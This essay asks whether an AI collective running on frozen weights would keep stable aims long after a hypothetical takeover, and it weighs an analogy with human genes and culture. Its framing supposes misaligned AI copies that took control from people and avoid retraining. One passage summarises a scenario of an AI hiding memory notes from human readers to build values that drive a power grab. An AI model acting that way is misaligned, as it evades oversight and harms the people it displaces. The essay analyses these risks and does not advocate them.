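# Human genes, human cultures, and whether frozen weights would limit an AI collective's aims

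## The argument from human culture to AI aims

Human societies have held very different values, although people everywhere share nearly the same genome. This is relevant to whether a group of artificial intelligence (AI) systems would keep the same aims over a very long time if their trained networks never changed.

The question comes from a hypothetical takeover in which many copies of one AI model have taken control of the world from people. The model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Nobody retrains it afterwards, and the copies may have a reason to avoid retraining, since it could change their aims. But they keep records, including notes on past work, plans, rules for dealing with one another, and arguments about what to do next. Each new copy starts from the same network as the first and reads some of what earlier copies wrote. After ten thousand years,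 the records are vast, and the network may be the only thing a working copy still shares with the copies that took over.

An AI collective is a group of many AI agents that work together and share records. Agents are systems that can act, for instance by running software, as well as answer questions. A collective's aims are what it treats as worth pursuing, as shown in its choices as well as its statements. If a collective kept stating its founding purpose but devoted all its resources to something else, its aims would have changed. Drift is cumulative change in a collective's aims, whether it happens at random or because some aims outcompete others.

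Whether an AI collective's aims hold or drift determines how much anyone could predict about the far future from the aims of the AI that takes over. If the aims hold, a good description of them at takeover is a good guide to the world a million years later. Small differences between models would then matter enormously, because a model that cares slightly about human survival and one that does not care at all would lead to different worlds for all of that time. If the aims drift, the description goes out of date, and the difference between the two models might matter for some centuries and then disappear. Drift would not necessarily be good news, because bad aims can change without improving. Researchers disagree about which to expect. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have argued that advanced AI could keep institutions stable for extremely long periods, whereas the economist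 Robin Hanson, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, sees no reason to expect digital minds made in the human image to have natural rates of drift very different from those of humans.

### Weights, context and memory

Most current AI agents run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained mainly on text. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output, and its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts. Once training ends, the weights determine how probable each possible response to an input is, and the system usually picks its response partly at random. Weights are frozen if nobody changes them after training.

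A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen, because its next output depends on its context, which is the text it has received or produced so far. A model that has just read a note about three failed plans will probably propose a different fourth plan from a model that has read nothing. Memory consists of records that an agent or group of agents writes in one session, meaning one run of interaction within a single context, and reads back into context in later sessions. The model is therefore part of a larger system that includes the software that stores notes and feeds them back, and this system can change a great deal while the model stays the same.

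Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort AI systems by where their learning after release takes place.

| Where learning takes place | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | Nothing | No change | A model that answers every query afresh |
| In context | The text in the current session | Until the session ends | A chatbot that uses what someone wrote earlier in the conversation |
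| In stored records | An external store | Across sessions | A chatbot's memory feature, or an agent's files of notes and skills |
| In the weights | The network itself | Across sessions | A network that keeps adjusting its weights in response to experience |

Memory features are already widely used, while automatic changes to the weights after release are still a research subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it does no learning after release. Systems with frozen weights are a broader category, since they can still learn in context and through stored records, as the collective in the takeover scenario does.

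They write a system's internal state as z and treat its response to an input x as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a system that never learns, z keeps its starting value. For the collective, z consists of the weights w, which are fixed, and m, everything the copies have read and stored, which can change. Its behaviour then follows p(· | w, m, x), and the question is how much changes in m alone can alter the collective's aims. Knowing that w is fixed does not settle this, because a network with frozen weights could be so responsive to m that suitable records would produce almost any aims, or training could have left it with aims that no record would shift.

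It also matters which copies share records. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that stored learning can be kept separate for each user or feed a single central system, and that copies of one released system diverge as they meet different users and tasks. Groups of copies with separate records could drift apart, while copies sharing one store would be more likely to drift together, if they drifted. Either way, the change would have to come through what the copies read. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that the beliefs an agent stores can effectively change its goals.

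### Genome, culture and dual inheritance

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA. People inherit theirs from their parents and keep it for life, apart from scattered mutations in individual cells. Genes affect behaviour by influencing how the body and brain develop. No human genome contains a language or a legal code, but genes affect how readily a child learns to speak and what tastes sweet or causes pain. The human genome changes slowly across a population, over generations, as some genetic variants become more common and others become rarer.

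Culture is information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from others by social learning. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* lists laws, gossip, technology, scientific theories, etiquette and feeding habits as culture, and values belong there too so far as people learn them from one another. Kulveit, in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, gives the example of the large crosses that climbers find on Alpine summits. Human biology partly explains why people like good food and comfortable temperatures, but it is much harder to see how biology alone would explain a wish to carry a cross up a three-kilometre mountain.

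Dual inheritance theory, also called gene-culture coevolution theory, treats genes and culture as two separate but closely intertwined inheritance systems (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025, *Not by Selection Alone*). Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began the work in the 1970s, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed it in the 1980s. Evolved biases in perception and motivation affect which ideas people pick up and pass on, and cultural practices change which genes are useful. The standard example is the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, which most people lose as they grow up. In populations with a long history of dairy farming, genetic variants that preserve the ability have become common, and Kasser and colleagues report that selection for them is among the strongest estimated in the human genome. Once the variants had spread, they may have made dairying more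 worthwhile.

The theory is useful for the AI question because in it, culture is passed on separately from genes, so values can change through learning while genes stay the same. Genes and culture still affect each other, as the milk example shows. The AI case is simpler in this respect, because with frozen weights the network affects what the copies write, but nothing they write changes the network.

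### Five steps from genomes to weights

The argument runs as follows.

1. The human genome has changed little over the period in which human cultures diverged.
2. The values of those cultures diverged widely.
3. So a nearly fixed genome limits values only loosely.
4. Frozen weights stand to an AI collective's aims as the genome stands to a culture's values.
5. So frozen weights would limit an AI collective's aims only loosely.

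The inference to step 3 rests on the principle that an unchanged factor cannot by itself explain why other things came to differ. If two peoples have the same genes and opposite views on revenge, something other than genes must explain the difference. Differences between societies can also show change over time, which is what the takeover scenario is about. If two peoples descend from one ancestral community and now disagree, they cannot both have kept its values.

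Even if steps 1 and 2 are true, the argument has two gaps. First, the human genome is nearly but not exactly the same everywhere, so small genetic differences between populations might account for part of the difference in their values. If they accounted for most of it, step 3 would fail. Second, differences between societies show that the genome does not fix the values on which they differ, but they are not evidence about the values that every society shares. An AI collective's aims might resemble the human values that vary between societies or the ones that are constant.

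Step 4 carries the whole passage from people to machines, and a reader could accept everything before it and still reject the conclusion.

### Parts of the argument in earlier writing

No single source appears to state all five steps, though several authors have proposed parts of them. Kulveit holds that biology leaves some human preferences unexplained, which is close to step 3, and adds that ideas can now spread and mutate on AI systems without passing through human brains. Kulveit is concerned with what such a culture would do to people, and does not compare genomes with weights.

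*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way an AI's values could change while its weights stay fixed. "Memetic" here means spreading by copying, as ideas do. The example is an AI that dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a note in a memory bank that people cannot read, and the note makes later copies more likely to share the concern. Over many such notes, a passing preference could become a long-term value strong enough to motivate a bid for power. Redwood Research describes this as a route to takeover, but the same mechanism could still work after a takeover.

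*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* examines a more general idea, the "alignment drift hypothesis". A warm pot in a cold room is a very particular arrangement of fast and slow molecules, which random motion soon scatters. An AI system with exactly the values its makers specified is also in a very particular state, and chaotic changes to its weights or memory might move it out of that state. If this is right, it should also apply to a misaligned collective, whose aims may be just as particular. But the comparison with heat depends on the changes being random, and they would not be random if the collective checked each new record against its existing aims before storing it.

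*AI identity is not tied to its model* (2026) comes closest to step 4. It concludes that context determines a large part of an agent's values, and that a world full of copies would look more like a civilisation than like a single agent. The post was prompted by Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another, and it draws these conclusions from cases there. One agent described its move from one company's model to another's as "waking up in a different body". Another spent nearly all its time spreading hadith, the reports of Muhammad's words and deeds.

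A commenter called this almost completely false. The commenter argued that training fixes a model's values, including going along with whatever the user seems to want, and that context only changes which actions serve those values. The hadith agent's behavior fits both views, because a model that was merely going along with its apparent task would behave the same way. The commenter therefore cited a case where context and training conflict. After a long exchange full of antisemitic talk, Anthropic's model Claude Opus refused to write a founding document for a self-improving AI that would kill off whole races, even though the conversation had led straight to it. This is decent evidence that some trained limits survive a hostile context, but it is one anecdote from one session, and the commenter conceded that gradual coaxing does get agents to accept worse and worse requests. The post's author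 replied that the limits still allow a wide range of behavior, since Claude will support any religion, depending on context, and copies that support different religions could already come into serious conflict.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as an aim. If the aim is "do what seems appropriate in the situation", then the hadith agent and an agent devoted to another faith have the same aim, and the aim has not drifted. But someone trying to predict what a collective will do with the world would still want to know which faith its agents were devoted to.

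### What an argument from analogy needs

The move from step 3 to step 5 is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of such arguments. A source and a target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. Here the source is human populations and the target is the AI collective. Both have an inherited base that hardly changes, and in both, behaviour also depends on what newcomers learn from those who came before. The further feature is wide divergence in values.

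Counting similarities is a bad way to judge such an argument. The encyclopedia repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do. Similarly, genomes and weights are both long strings of information that can exist in many copies, but neither fact has any bearing on whether values drift.

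The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. In the source, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and no essential part of that causal story may be known to be missing in the target. In the human case, the story is roughly that genes produce a brain that takes many of its values from other people, so those values change when people teach one another different things. The corresponding story for the collective would be that frozen weights produce a system that takes its aims from what it reads. If training instead produces a system whose aims are already set and which takes only facts and methods from its reading, the analogy lacks an essential part of the causal story and fails, however good it is elsewhere.

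An analogy may fail even when the causal story about its source is sound. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, recalls that heat passes from hot bodies to cold ones much as a fluid flows, which led physicists to conclude that heat was a substance whose total amount never changes. The likeness was real and the causal story made sense, but by the middle of the nineteenth century James Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work, so the total does change. Norton argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that each needs support from a fact about the particular case. Step 4 would need a fact about how neural networks respond to accumulated records, which anthropology cannot supply.

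The encyclopedia also distinguishes between using an analogy to show that a conclusion deserves investigation and using it to show that the conclusion has a particular degree of probability. The human record can probably show, with little other support, that step 5 deserves investigation, since human values changed greatly while the inherited base stayed nearly fixed. Establishing how probable step 5 is would be harder, because human populations are only one case and "only loosely" does not yet have a definite meaning for either genes or weights.

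## What it means for genes to limit culture

How loosely the genome limits human values depends on the kind of limit. Someone who claims that genes limit culture could mean any of four things:

- Range: there are values that no human being can acquire, whatever their upbringing.
- Bias: people can acquire many different values but pick up some more readily than others.
- Selection: people whose values cost them children leave fewer descendants, so over many generations those values disappear, or the inherited dispositions behind them do.
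- Return: if something pushes a culture away from the values that come easily to people, the culture tends to move back once the pushing stops.

Celibate religious orders are a hard test of all four claims, since few values reduce a person's own reproduction more. Monks and nuns have taken vows of celibacy for well over a thousand years, in Christian and Buddhist countries alike, so celibacy is clearly within the human range. The evidence fits the bias claim better. Only a minority has ever joined, and the orders rely on vows, enclosure and supervision, which suggests that celibacy is harder to keep up than most ways of living. Selection works against the monks' own genes, but the order can survive by recruiting other people's children. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect with several thousand members in nineteenth-century America, dwindled to a handful only after they ran short of converts.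 On the return claim, European monasteries repeatedly grew lax and reformers repeatedly restored the old rule, so there was a pull away from the rule, but an institution that kept working against it could resist it for centuries.

Genetic limits on the range of culture are easier to find in perception than in values. No school of painting works in ultraviolet, because people can't see it. Ehrlich and Feldman (2003) accept that genetic evolution biased how people perceive the world and gave them the capacity for culture. They say the nature-nurture debate has instead been about why people and societies differ from one another. But the shared limits are the important ones for an AI collective, because all the copies have the same weights and the question is how far their aims could move within whatever limits those weights set.

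### The leash and the epigenetic rules

The best-known image of genetic limits comes from the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who wrote in 1978 that "the genes hold culture on a leash". Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind* quotes the rest of the passage, in which Wilson says that the leash is very long but that values will inevitably be constrained by their effects on the human gene pool. This selection claim is about what happens over many generations and is compatible with a single generation believing almost anything.

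Wilson and Charles Lumsden proposed a more detailed mechanism in their 1981 book *Genes, Mind, and Culture*. Genes affect how the nervous system develops, so people notice, remember and enjoy some things more easily than others. Lumsden and Wilson called these regularities epigenetic rules. *Précis of Genes, Mind, and Culture* (Lumsden and Wilson, 1982) describes a circuit in which the rules bias individual choices, those choices add up to a pattern of culture, and natural selection then favours people whose biases serve them well in that culture, which changes the genes.

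Wilson used colour words as an example in a 1982 BBC radio discussion (transcribed in Maddox, Wilson and colleagues, 1984, *Genes, Mind and Culture*). The wavelength of light varies continuously, but cells in the eye and brain divide it into four basic colours. Speakers of twenty languages placed their colour words near the middle of those four regions rather than on the boundaries. In New Guinea, people whose language had few colour words took twice as long to learn invented words for boundary colours as for central ones. They could still learn the boundary words, so this is a bias rather than a limit on range.

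Lumsden and Wilson's model starts with the chance that a person switches options at each decision, and this chance can depend on what other people are choosing. The result is an "ethnographic curve", which gives the proportion of societies in which 10% of people prefer some option, the proportion in which 20% do, and so on. A much cruder calculation than theirs shows how a small individual bias can have a large effect on societies. Suppose each person has a 55% chance of choosing the first of two customs, and everyone then adopts the majority's choice. About 84% of societies of 101 people would end up with the first custom, as would more than 99.9% of societies of 1,001. A bias too small to notice in any one person could therefore determine what nearly every large society does, provided that people make their first choices independently. They often don't, and if they watch their neighbours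 before choosing, a few early choices can lead a whole society to either custom.

Culture also affects genetic evolution. Lumsden and Wilson concluded that some genetic evolution of the brain and mind can easily happen within thirty or forty generations, or about 1,000 years, and called this the thousand-year rule. If they were right, genes could partly keep up with historical change, and some differences between societies might have a genetic basis.

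Their favourite example of an epigenetic rule was incest avoidance. Children who grow up in close contact during roughly their first six years seldom feel full sexual attraction to each other as adults, an idea that the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck put forward in 1891. Two customs come close to testing it. Unrelated children raised together in Israeli kibbutzim rarely married one another. Some families in Taiwan adopted a small girl as a future wife for their son, and these marriages tended to produce fewer children and more divorces than others. *Sociobiological Explanations of Incest Avoidance* (1990) argues that the research doesn't justify firm conclusions about a biological basis. In *Rethinking Incest Avoidance*, the philosopher Robert A. Wilson defends a version of Westermarck's idea and attributes its limited appeal among cultural anthropologists to their commitment to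 explaining incest avoidance by convention.

Even if Westermarck was right, the bias leaves much about a society's marriage rules undetermined. Royal families in Egypt, Peru and Hawaii married brothers to sisters. And an aversion to one's own childhood companions doesn't settle which other marriages a society forbids. In the BBC discussion, the geneticist John Turner pointed out that the Western Christian rite lets a brother and sister marry a sister and brother from another family, while the Eastern rite does not. He asked when a difference like that would be genetic. Wilson replied that the models could start from a uniform human genetic structure and still predict patterns of diversity.

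### Replies to the leash

The philosopher Anthony Quinton complained in the same discussion that nothing could count against the theory. Lumsden and Wilson had written that even perfect indifference between options must have a genetic code behind it, so genes would have either caused or allowed anything people did. Quinton said that by this reasoning, the police determine the writing of nature poetry because they do nothing to stop it. The same mistake is easy to make about AI, because everything a collective does depends partly on its weights. But the claim that the weights limit its aims has no content unless they rule some aims out or make them less likely.

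The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked the theory in The New York Review of Books in 1983, in a review of *Promethean Fire*, Lumsden and Wilson's popular version of it. Gould accepted that there are biological universals, but thought the book's seven examples constrained culture very little. They included incest avoidance, colour vocabulary, babies' preference for sugar over water, and phobias about snakes and thunderstorms. Gould argued that a culture on a taut one-foot leash differs in kind from one on a loose cord that permits a broad range of institutions, and that these examples suggested the loose cord. Gould also thought it almost surely false that genes commonly shape the differences between cultures. Neighbouring peoples differ sharply in their basic beliefs, and a culture can rise or collapse within a few generations, which is too fast for natural selection to play much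 part.

The argument about speed is strong, but the argument from the list is weaker because inherited biases are easiest to demonstrate in infants and in simple perception. A list of those biases would look trivial even if people also had inherited biases about loyalty or punishment.

Later research has mostly undermined Lumsden and Wilson's account of differences between societies. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, report that Lumsden and Wilson's conclusions depended on two assumptions that researchers have since discredited: that people inherit little culture from earlier generations, and that strong genetic biases govern which cultural traits they adopt. This removes the main reason to expect that genetic differences underlie cultural ones, but it doesn't rule out biases that all people share.

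### Culture as a second inheritance system

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and later Boyd and Richerson, started from the fact that people can learn from many others besides their parents. A value can therefore spread even if the people who hold it have fewer children, as long as they have enough influence over other people's children. Much of the theory concerns transmission biases, the habits that affect what people copy and from whom. Henrich and McElreath describe three of these biases in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*.

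Content bias is a preference for some ideas because of what they are. It may be inherited, but people can also learn it, since someone who has accepted one idea will more readily accept others that fit with it. *The Role of Canalization and Plasticity in the Evolution of Musical Creativity* (Podlipniak, 2021) makes the same distinction for music, where some biases are inborn and others come from growing up with a particular culture's intervals and rhythms. Learned biases complicate the idea that genes hold culture on a leash, because culture can change which ideas people find attractive.

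Prestige bias is a tendency to copy successful or respected people. Learners often cannot tell whether a good farmer's harvest comes from the planting method or from the sacrifices to the spirits, so they copy both, and useless or even harmful practices can spread. Henrich and McElreath argue that natural selection can still favour prestige bias, because learners would be worse off working everything out for themselves.

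Conformity bias is the tendency to copy the majority. Suppose each hunter, judging alone, has a 60% chance of noticing that blowguns work slightly better than bows. A newcomer who looks at ten hunters and does what most of them do has about a 75% chance of choosing the blowgun. But conformity preserves whatever the majority does, good or bad. Both conformity and prestige bias could be fully inherited and identical in everyone without favouring any particular value.

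An equation by George Price describes how a trait changes from one generation of learners to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is 1 for a person who holds some value and 0 for one who doesn't, z̄ is the proportion who hold it, and w is a person's influence on the next generation relative to the average. The first term measures selection and is positive if holders have more influence than other people. The second measures transformation, the average difference between what learners end up with and what the people they learned from had, weighted by those people's influence.

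Suppose 10% of people hold a value and have 1.2 times the average influence. Selection adds 2 percentage points, raising the proportion to 12%. If a quarter of those who would have learned the value drop or alter it, transformation takes away 3 points, and the proportion falls to 9% despite the holders' above-average influence. Daniel Nettle explains in *What is cultural evolution like?* that the transformation term is usually negligible for genes, because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA does. In culture the term can be large, because human learners respond to the content of what they learn.

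### How far selection keeps culture in line

Sociobiologists argued that culture must broadly serve reproduction, because natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture if learned behaviour tended to reduce reproduction. Their critics held that any biological limits on culture were too weak to matter. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) tested both positions on an imaginary animal called the snerdwump.

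Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states, each of which calls for a different behaviour. In every generation there is a probability u of a disturbance, after which either state is equally likely. Some snerdwumps find out the current state for themselves, which costs them a fraction c of the benefit of behaving correctly. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, at a cost s. Copying pays while it is rare, because most models have up-to-date information, but as it spreads, the information goes stale. Selection settles at the point where both methods pay equally well. The correlation between behaviour and what the environment calls for is then

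r = (1 − c) / ((1 − u)(1 − s))

as long as copying is efficient enough to evolve at all. Suppose copying is free and u is 0.1. If learning alone uses up 20% of the benefit, r is about 0.89, and a theory that ignored culture would explain 79% of the variation in behaviour (r²). If it uses up 90%, r is about 0.11 and the same theory would explain about 1%. Rogers concluded that neither side could rely on general principles, since biological limits may be strong for some behaviours and negligible for others.

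Values are probably closer to the second case, because few people could work out by trial and error which moral code would leave them the most descendants. But the model assumes that the payoff of a behaviour doesn't depend on how many others do it. Rogers warns that this makes the model a poor guide to social behaviour, which most moral rules are about.

### Evoked culture and cultural attraction

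The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued in 1992 that much of what looks like transmitted culture is evoked, meaning that everyone has the same evolved psychology, which responds differently to different surroundings. They imagined replacing every person on Earth with an identical jukebox that chooses songs according to its location and the date. The jukeboxes in Rio would all play the same songs, and those in Beijing would play different ones, although no jukebox had learned from another. Food sharing may be a real example. People might share more widely where hunting depends heavily on luck, even if no one taught them to.

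Henrich and McElreath reply with the story of Robert Burke's expedition across Australia, which set out in 1860. Burke and two companions, Wills and King, ran out of supplies and came to depend on bread made from nardoo, a fern that is toxic unless people process it properly. Local Aboriginal people knew how to do this, but the explorers didn't, and Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yantruwanta people took him in. Being in the same desert and having the same human psychology as the local people had not given the explorers their knowledge. This is good evidence that people must learn complicated techniques from others, but a preference such as willingness to share food could still be evoked, because people can arrive at it without generations of experiment.

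The anthropologists Dan Sperber and Olivier Morin give more weight to the transformation term in Price's equation. In their view, people seldom copy an idea exactly but rebuild it from what they saw or heard. They tend to do this in similar ways, so over many retellings ideas drift towards certain forms, called attractors. Sperber's example is a careless storyteller who has the hunter rescue Little Red Riding Hood from the wolf's belly but forgets the grandmother. Listeners who retell the story will probably put her back. Nettle points to experiments in which each participant learns from exactly one person and passes the material to exactly one other. The selection term is therefore zero by design, but the material still changes in regular ways within about half a dozen steps.

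In *Recent Critiques of Dual Inheritance Theory*, Richerson criticizes Morin for doubting that imitation and adaptation matter much in cultural evolution. He treats Morin's case as one of several criticisms based on human nature, and agrees with the philosopher Tim Lewens that these are faulty. In his own book, Lewens argues that most criticisms of dual inheritance theory are either mistaken or not fatal. Richerson is defending a theory he helped to found, but the nardoo case supports him, because people often follow such methods without knowing why they work and so have little to rebuild them from. Celibacy seems to fit Sperber and Morin's view better, since keeping the rule from softening took constant effort.

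### Predictions for learners with one fixed endowment

The theories make different predictions about groups of learners who all have the same endowment, if that endowment never changes.

| Theory | Two groups in the same surroundings but with different histories | A group pushed into unusual values and then left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson's original leash | Can differ indefinitely | Stays put, unless the values destroy the group |
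| Epigenetic rules | Differ partly by chance, with some values more common than others | Tends to move back, but slowly if people mostly copy one another |
| Dual inheritance | Can differ widely and keep diverging | May stay put if the new values have become the majority's |
| Evoked culture | Have the same values | Moves back as soon as its surroundings are normal again |
| Cultural attraction | Become more alike, so far as the attractors come from the shared endowment | Moves back over repeated retellings |

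The original leash applies least to a collective with frozen weights because it worked through births and deaths. If the learners never change, selection can't replace them with others who would find the harmful value less appealing. The thousand-year rule stops applying for the same reason. Any remaining pull must come from biases the learners started with, and it could last as long as they do.

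## How stable the human genome has been

The argument from human culture assumes that genes stayed nearly the same while cultures diverged. Genes do change, so this assumption depends on how fast they change compared with values.

### How fast selection works

Many genes come in several versions, called alleles. Natural selection makes an allele more common if people who carry it leave more surviving children than people who don't. Suppose each copy multiplies a person's expected number of surviving children by 1 + s. If p is the allele's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of the gene in the population, then the odds p/(1 − p) grow by the same factor every generation. After n generations,

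pₙ / (1 − pₙ) = (1 + s)ⁿ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

An allele with a 1% advantage (s = 0.01) needs about 460 generations to rise from a frequency of 1% to 50%, and about 680 to reach 90%. At 29 years per generation, that is roughly 13,000 and 20,000 years. Most new mutations with this advantage disappear early, because each begins as one copy in one person and has only about a 2% chance of avoiding random loss.

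Values can change far faster than genes. In Gallup's polls, 4% of American adults approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. An allele with a 1% advantage would have gone from 4% to 4.1% in those 63 years, and would need about 17,000 years to reach 94%. Part of the change came from younger people replacing older ones, but 63 years is too short for natural selection to have made the young much different genetically from their grandparents.

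Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, explain the difference in speed with a version of the breeder's equation, which farmers' advisers use to predict the results of selective breeding:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time. S measures how far the people who pass the trait on differ from the average, and h² is the share of the variation in the trait that people inherit, whether through genes or through learning. G is the average time between receiving the trait and passing it on. G is decades for genes, whereas someone can repeat an opinion minutes after hearing it. If h² and S were the same for both, a value that people passed on after a year would change 29 times as fast as a genetic trait. The equation only shows how fast culture can change, and some parts of culture last much longer, such as the rule of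 the celibate orders, which they kept for more than a thousand years.

### Genes that changed because of culture

The best-documented case of culture changing genes is the spread of adult milk digestion, or lactase persistence, among dairying peoples. Hawks notes in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that it was not selected for where dairy animals were unimportant to the diet, and that different mutations spread in different dairying populations. This pattern is hard to explain by common ancestry alone.

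Kasser and colleagues report that the strength of selection for digesting lactose does not seem to match how much milk people used. One possible reason is that people could cope with milk without a genetic mutation, for example by fermenting it into yogurt, which lowers the lactose content.

The evidence on starch is thinner. People differ in how many copies they carry of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. Studies of ancient DNA suggest that copy numbers may have risen after people took up farming. Kasser and colleagues also mention a proposal that rice growing in East Asia led people to drink more alcohol, which favoured gene variants that affect how the body processes it.

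Malaria resistance is probably the clearest case after milk. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease, so selection keeps the allele at a moderate frequency. In 1958 the anthropologist Frank Livingstone linked its spread in West Africa to farming, because clearing forest created sunlit pools where malaria mosquitoes breed. Hawks dates many malaria adaptations to the last 10,000 years.

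All of these cases concern food or disease. This may be partly because a single gene with a large effect on digestion is much easier to detect than thousands of genes with tiny effects on temperament. Still, these textbook cases of culture affecting human genes are not examples of genetic change altering people's values.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

In April 2026, David Reich's laboratory at Harvard published a much larger search in *Nature*, titled *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues). The team analysed the genomes of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, 10,016 of them with new data, and 6,438 modern people. The ancient samples span 18,000 years, though the main findings concern the last 10,000.

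Migration complicates such a study, because an allele can become common in a region when its carriers move there. The team therefore worked out how closely the people in the sample were related to each other. For each of 9.7 million variants, they then tested whether knowing when a person lived helped predict the variant's frequency better than those relationships alone. Hawks compares this to finding asteroids by looking for points of light that move against the background stars, except that the stars are moving too.

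The team found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. The previous record for a single ancient-DNA study was 21. The main risk allele for coeliac disease rose from about 0% to 20% in 4,000 years, perhaps because it helped against some infection. The allele for blood type B rose from about 0% to 10% in 6,000 years. Some changes reversed, as when an allele that makes people more vulnerable to tuberculosis rose to about 9% and then fell to 3% over the last 3,000 years. The team projects at least 3,800 separate cases of selection in all, which Hawks puts at roughly one-sixth of protein-coding genes.

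This much selection is evidence against any claim that human evolution stopped when farming began. But Akbari and colleagues estimate that directional selection, which consistently favors or disfavors an allele, accounts for only about 2% of the changes in allele frequency. Migration, chance and other kinds of selection account for the rest.

The method assumes that selection on each allele had constant strength, so it probably missed many cases where selection came and went. Its data also cover only one part of the world. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) tested DNA from 7,244 people from five regions, including Africa and the Americas, and found 31 signals of selection. These searches find far more signals when they have more genomes to work with, so the smaller number doesn't show that selection was rarer elsewhere.

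### Whether selection changed behaviour

The study has two results about behaviour that seem to conflict. The first comes from comparing the selected variants with the variants that affect various traits in living people. The selected variants account for 5.7 times as much of the inherited variation in blood, immune and inflammatory traits as their number alone would suggest. The figure is 1.2 for behavioural traits and 1.0 for psychiatric and neurological ones. Neither is clearly different from 1, which is the value expected if there were no connection.

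The second result uses polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait. Over 10,000 years, the average score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the score for years of schooling by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. The score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74. Akbari and colleagues reconcile the two results by suggesting that selection on brain traits was spread across so many variants that few of them changed enough in frequency to stand out. They had to exclude between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome from the analysis before the signals for test performance, schooling and income disappeared.

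The shifts in the scores are probably real. The team also found the schooling result when they used estimates of the variants' effects from studies of East Asians. They found it more weakly with estimates from comparisons within families, which avoid many of the usual confusions between ancestry and environment. It is much less clear what the shifts meant for anyone's behaviour. Intelligence tests and household income in the modern sense did not exist in the Bronze Age. The variants behind these scores also overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. Hawks adds that a score built from living people may predict poorly in ancient populations, where different variants tended to occur together.

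A change in a score also predicts a smaller change in the trait, measured in standard deviations. If a score accounts for a tenth of the variation in a trait, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of about 0.23 standard deviations in the trait, even if the score works equally well in both periods.

None of the twelve traits that the paper highlights is a value, though smoking is probably the nearest. So the study doesn't show whether inherited dispositions towards, say, obedience or revenge changed over the same period. The signals for test performance, schooling and income come mostly from before 2,000 years ago and then fade towards zero. In those last 2,000 years, the peoples of West Eurasia gave up gladiatorial games, mostly converted to Christianity or Islam, and eventually outlawed slavery. Any genetic change that drove these shifts in values would have to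 be of a kind that these scores don't pick up.

### Migration and chance

Natural selection gets most of the attention in gene-culture coevolution theory, and Kasser and colleagues think it gets too much. They distinguish a narrow version of the theory, which covers only selection, as in the milk example, from a broad version that also includes migration and genetic drift. Drift is random change in allele frequencies, and it is strongest in small populations. Culture influences both migration and drift, since customs and technology affect where people go, whom they have children with and how large their populations are.

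One example of migration is the Kula ring, a network of ceremonial gift exchange between islands in Melanesia. People sailed long distances to take part, and their voyages may have affected the pattern of genetic variation across the islands. This could happen without any allele being useful.

Simon and Coop (2024), cited by Kasser and colleagues, attribute virtually all the change in European allele frequencies over the last 5,000 years to migration and drift. Much of that change came from the arrival of the Yamnaya, steppe herders who may have spread because they had wagons and horses. Selection for milk digestion was also under way in Europe during this period, but it had almost no effect on the genome as a whole.

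Migration makes history harder to use as evidence. Europeans today probably have very different values from Europeans of 3000 BC, but their ancestry is also partly different. A region's values can change because its inhabitants change their minds or because other people move in, and only the first is a good parallel for an AI collective whose copies all run on the same network.

### Whether culture is overtaking genes

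Waring, an economist, and Wood, an ecologist, argue in the version of their paper that *BioScience* published in 2025 that culture is replacing genes as the main way humans adapt. This is a stronger claim than that culture changes faster than genes.

Waring and Wood divide the process into three stages. In the first, genes for learning from others spread, and they say this is the only stage in which genes really constrain culture. In the second, genes and culture change together, as happened with dairying and the ability to digest milk in adulthood. In the third, which they call preemption, culture solves problems before genes can respond. Glasses correct poor eyesight, so selection against it weakens. Caesarean sections save women who would once have died in childbirth, and their daughters are then more likely to need caesareans. Waring and Wood think humans have recently entered the third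 stage but are a long way from completing the transition, and they concede that genotype still plays an "overwhelmingly large role" in human traits.

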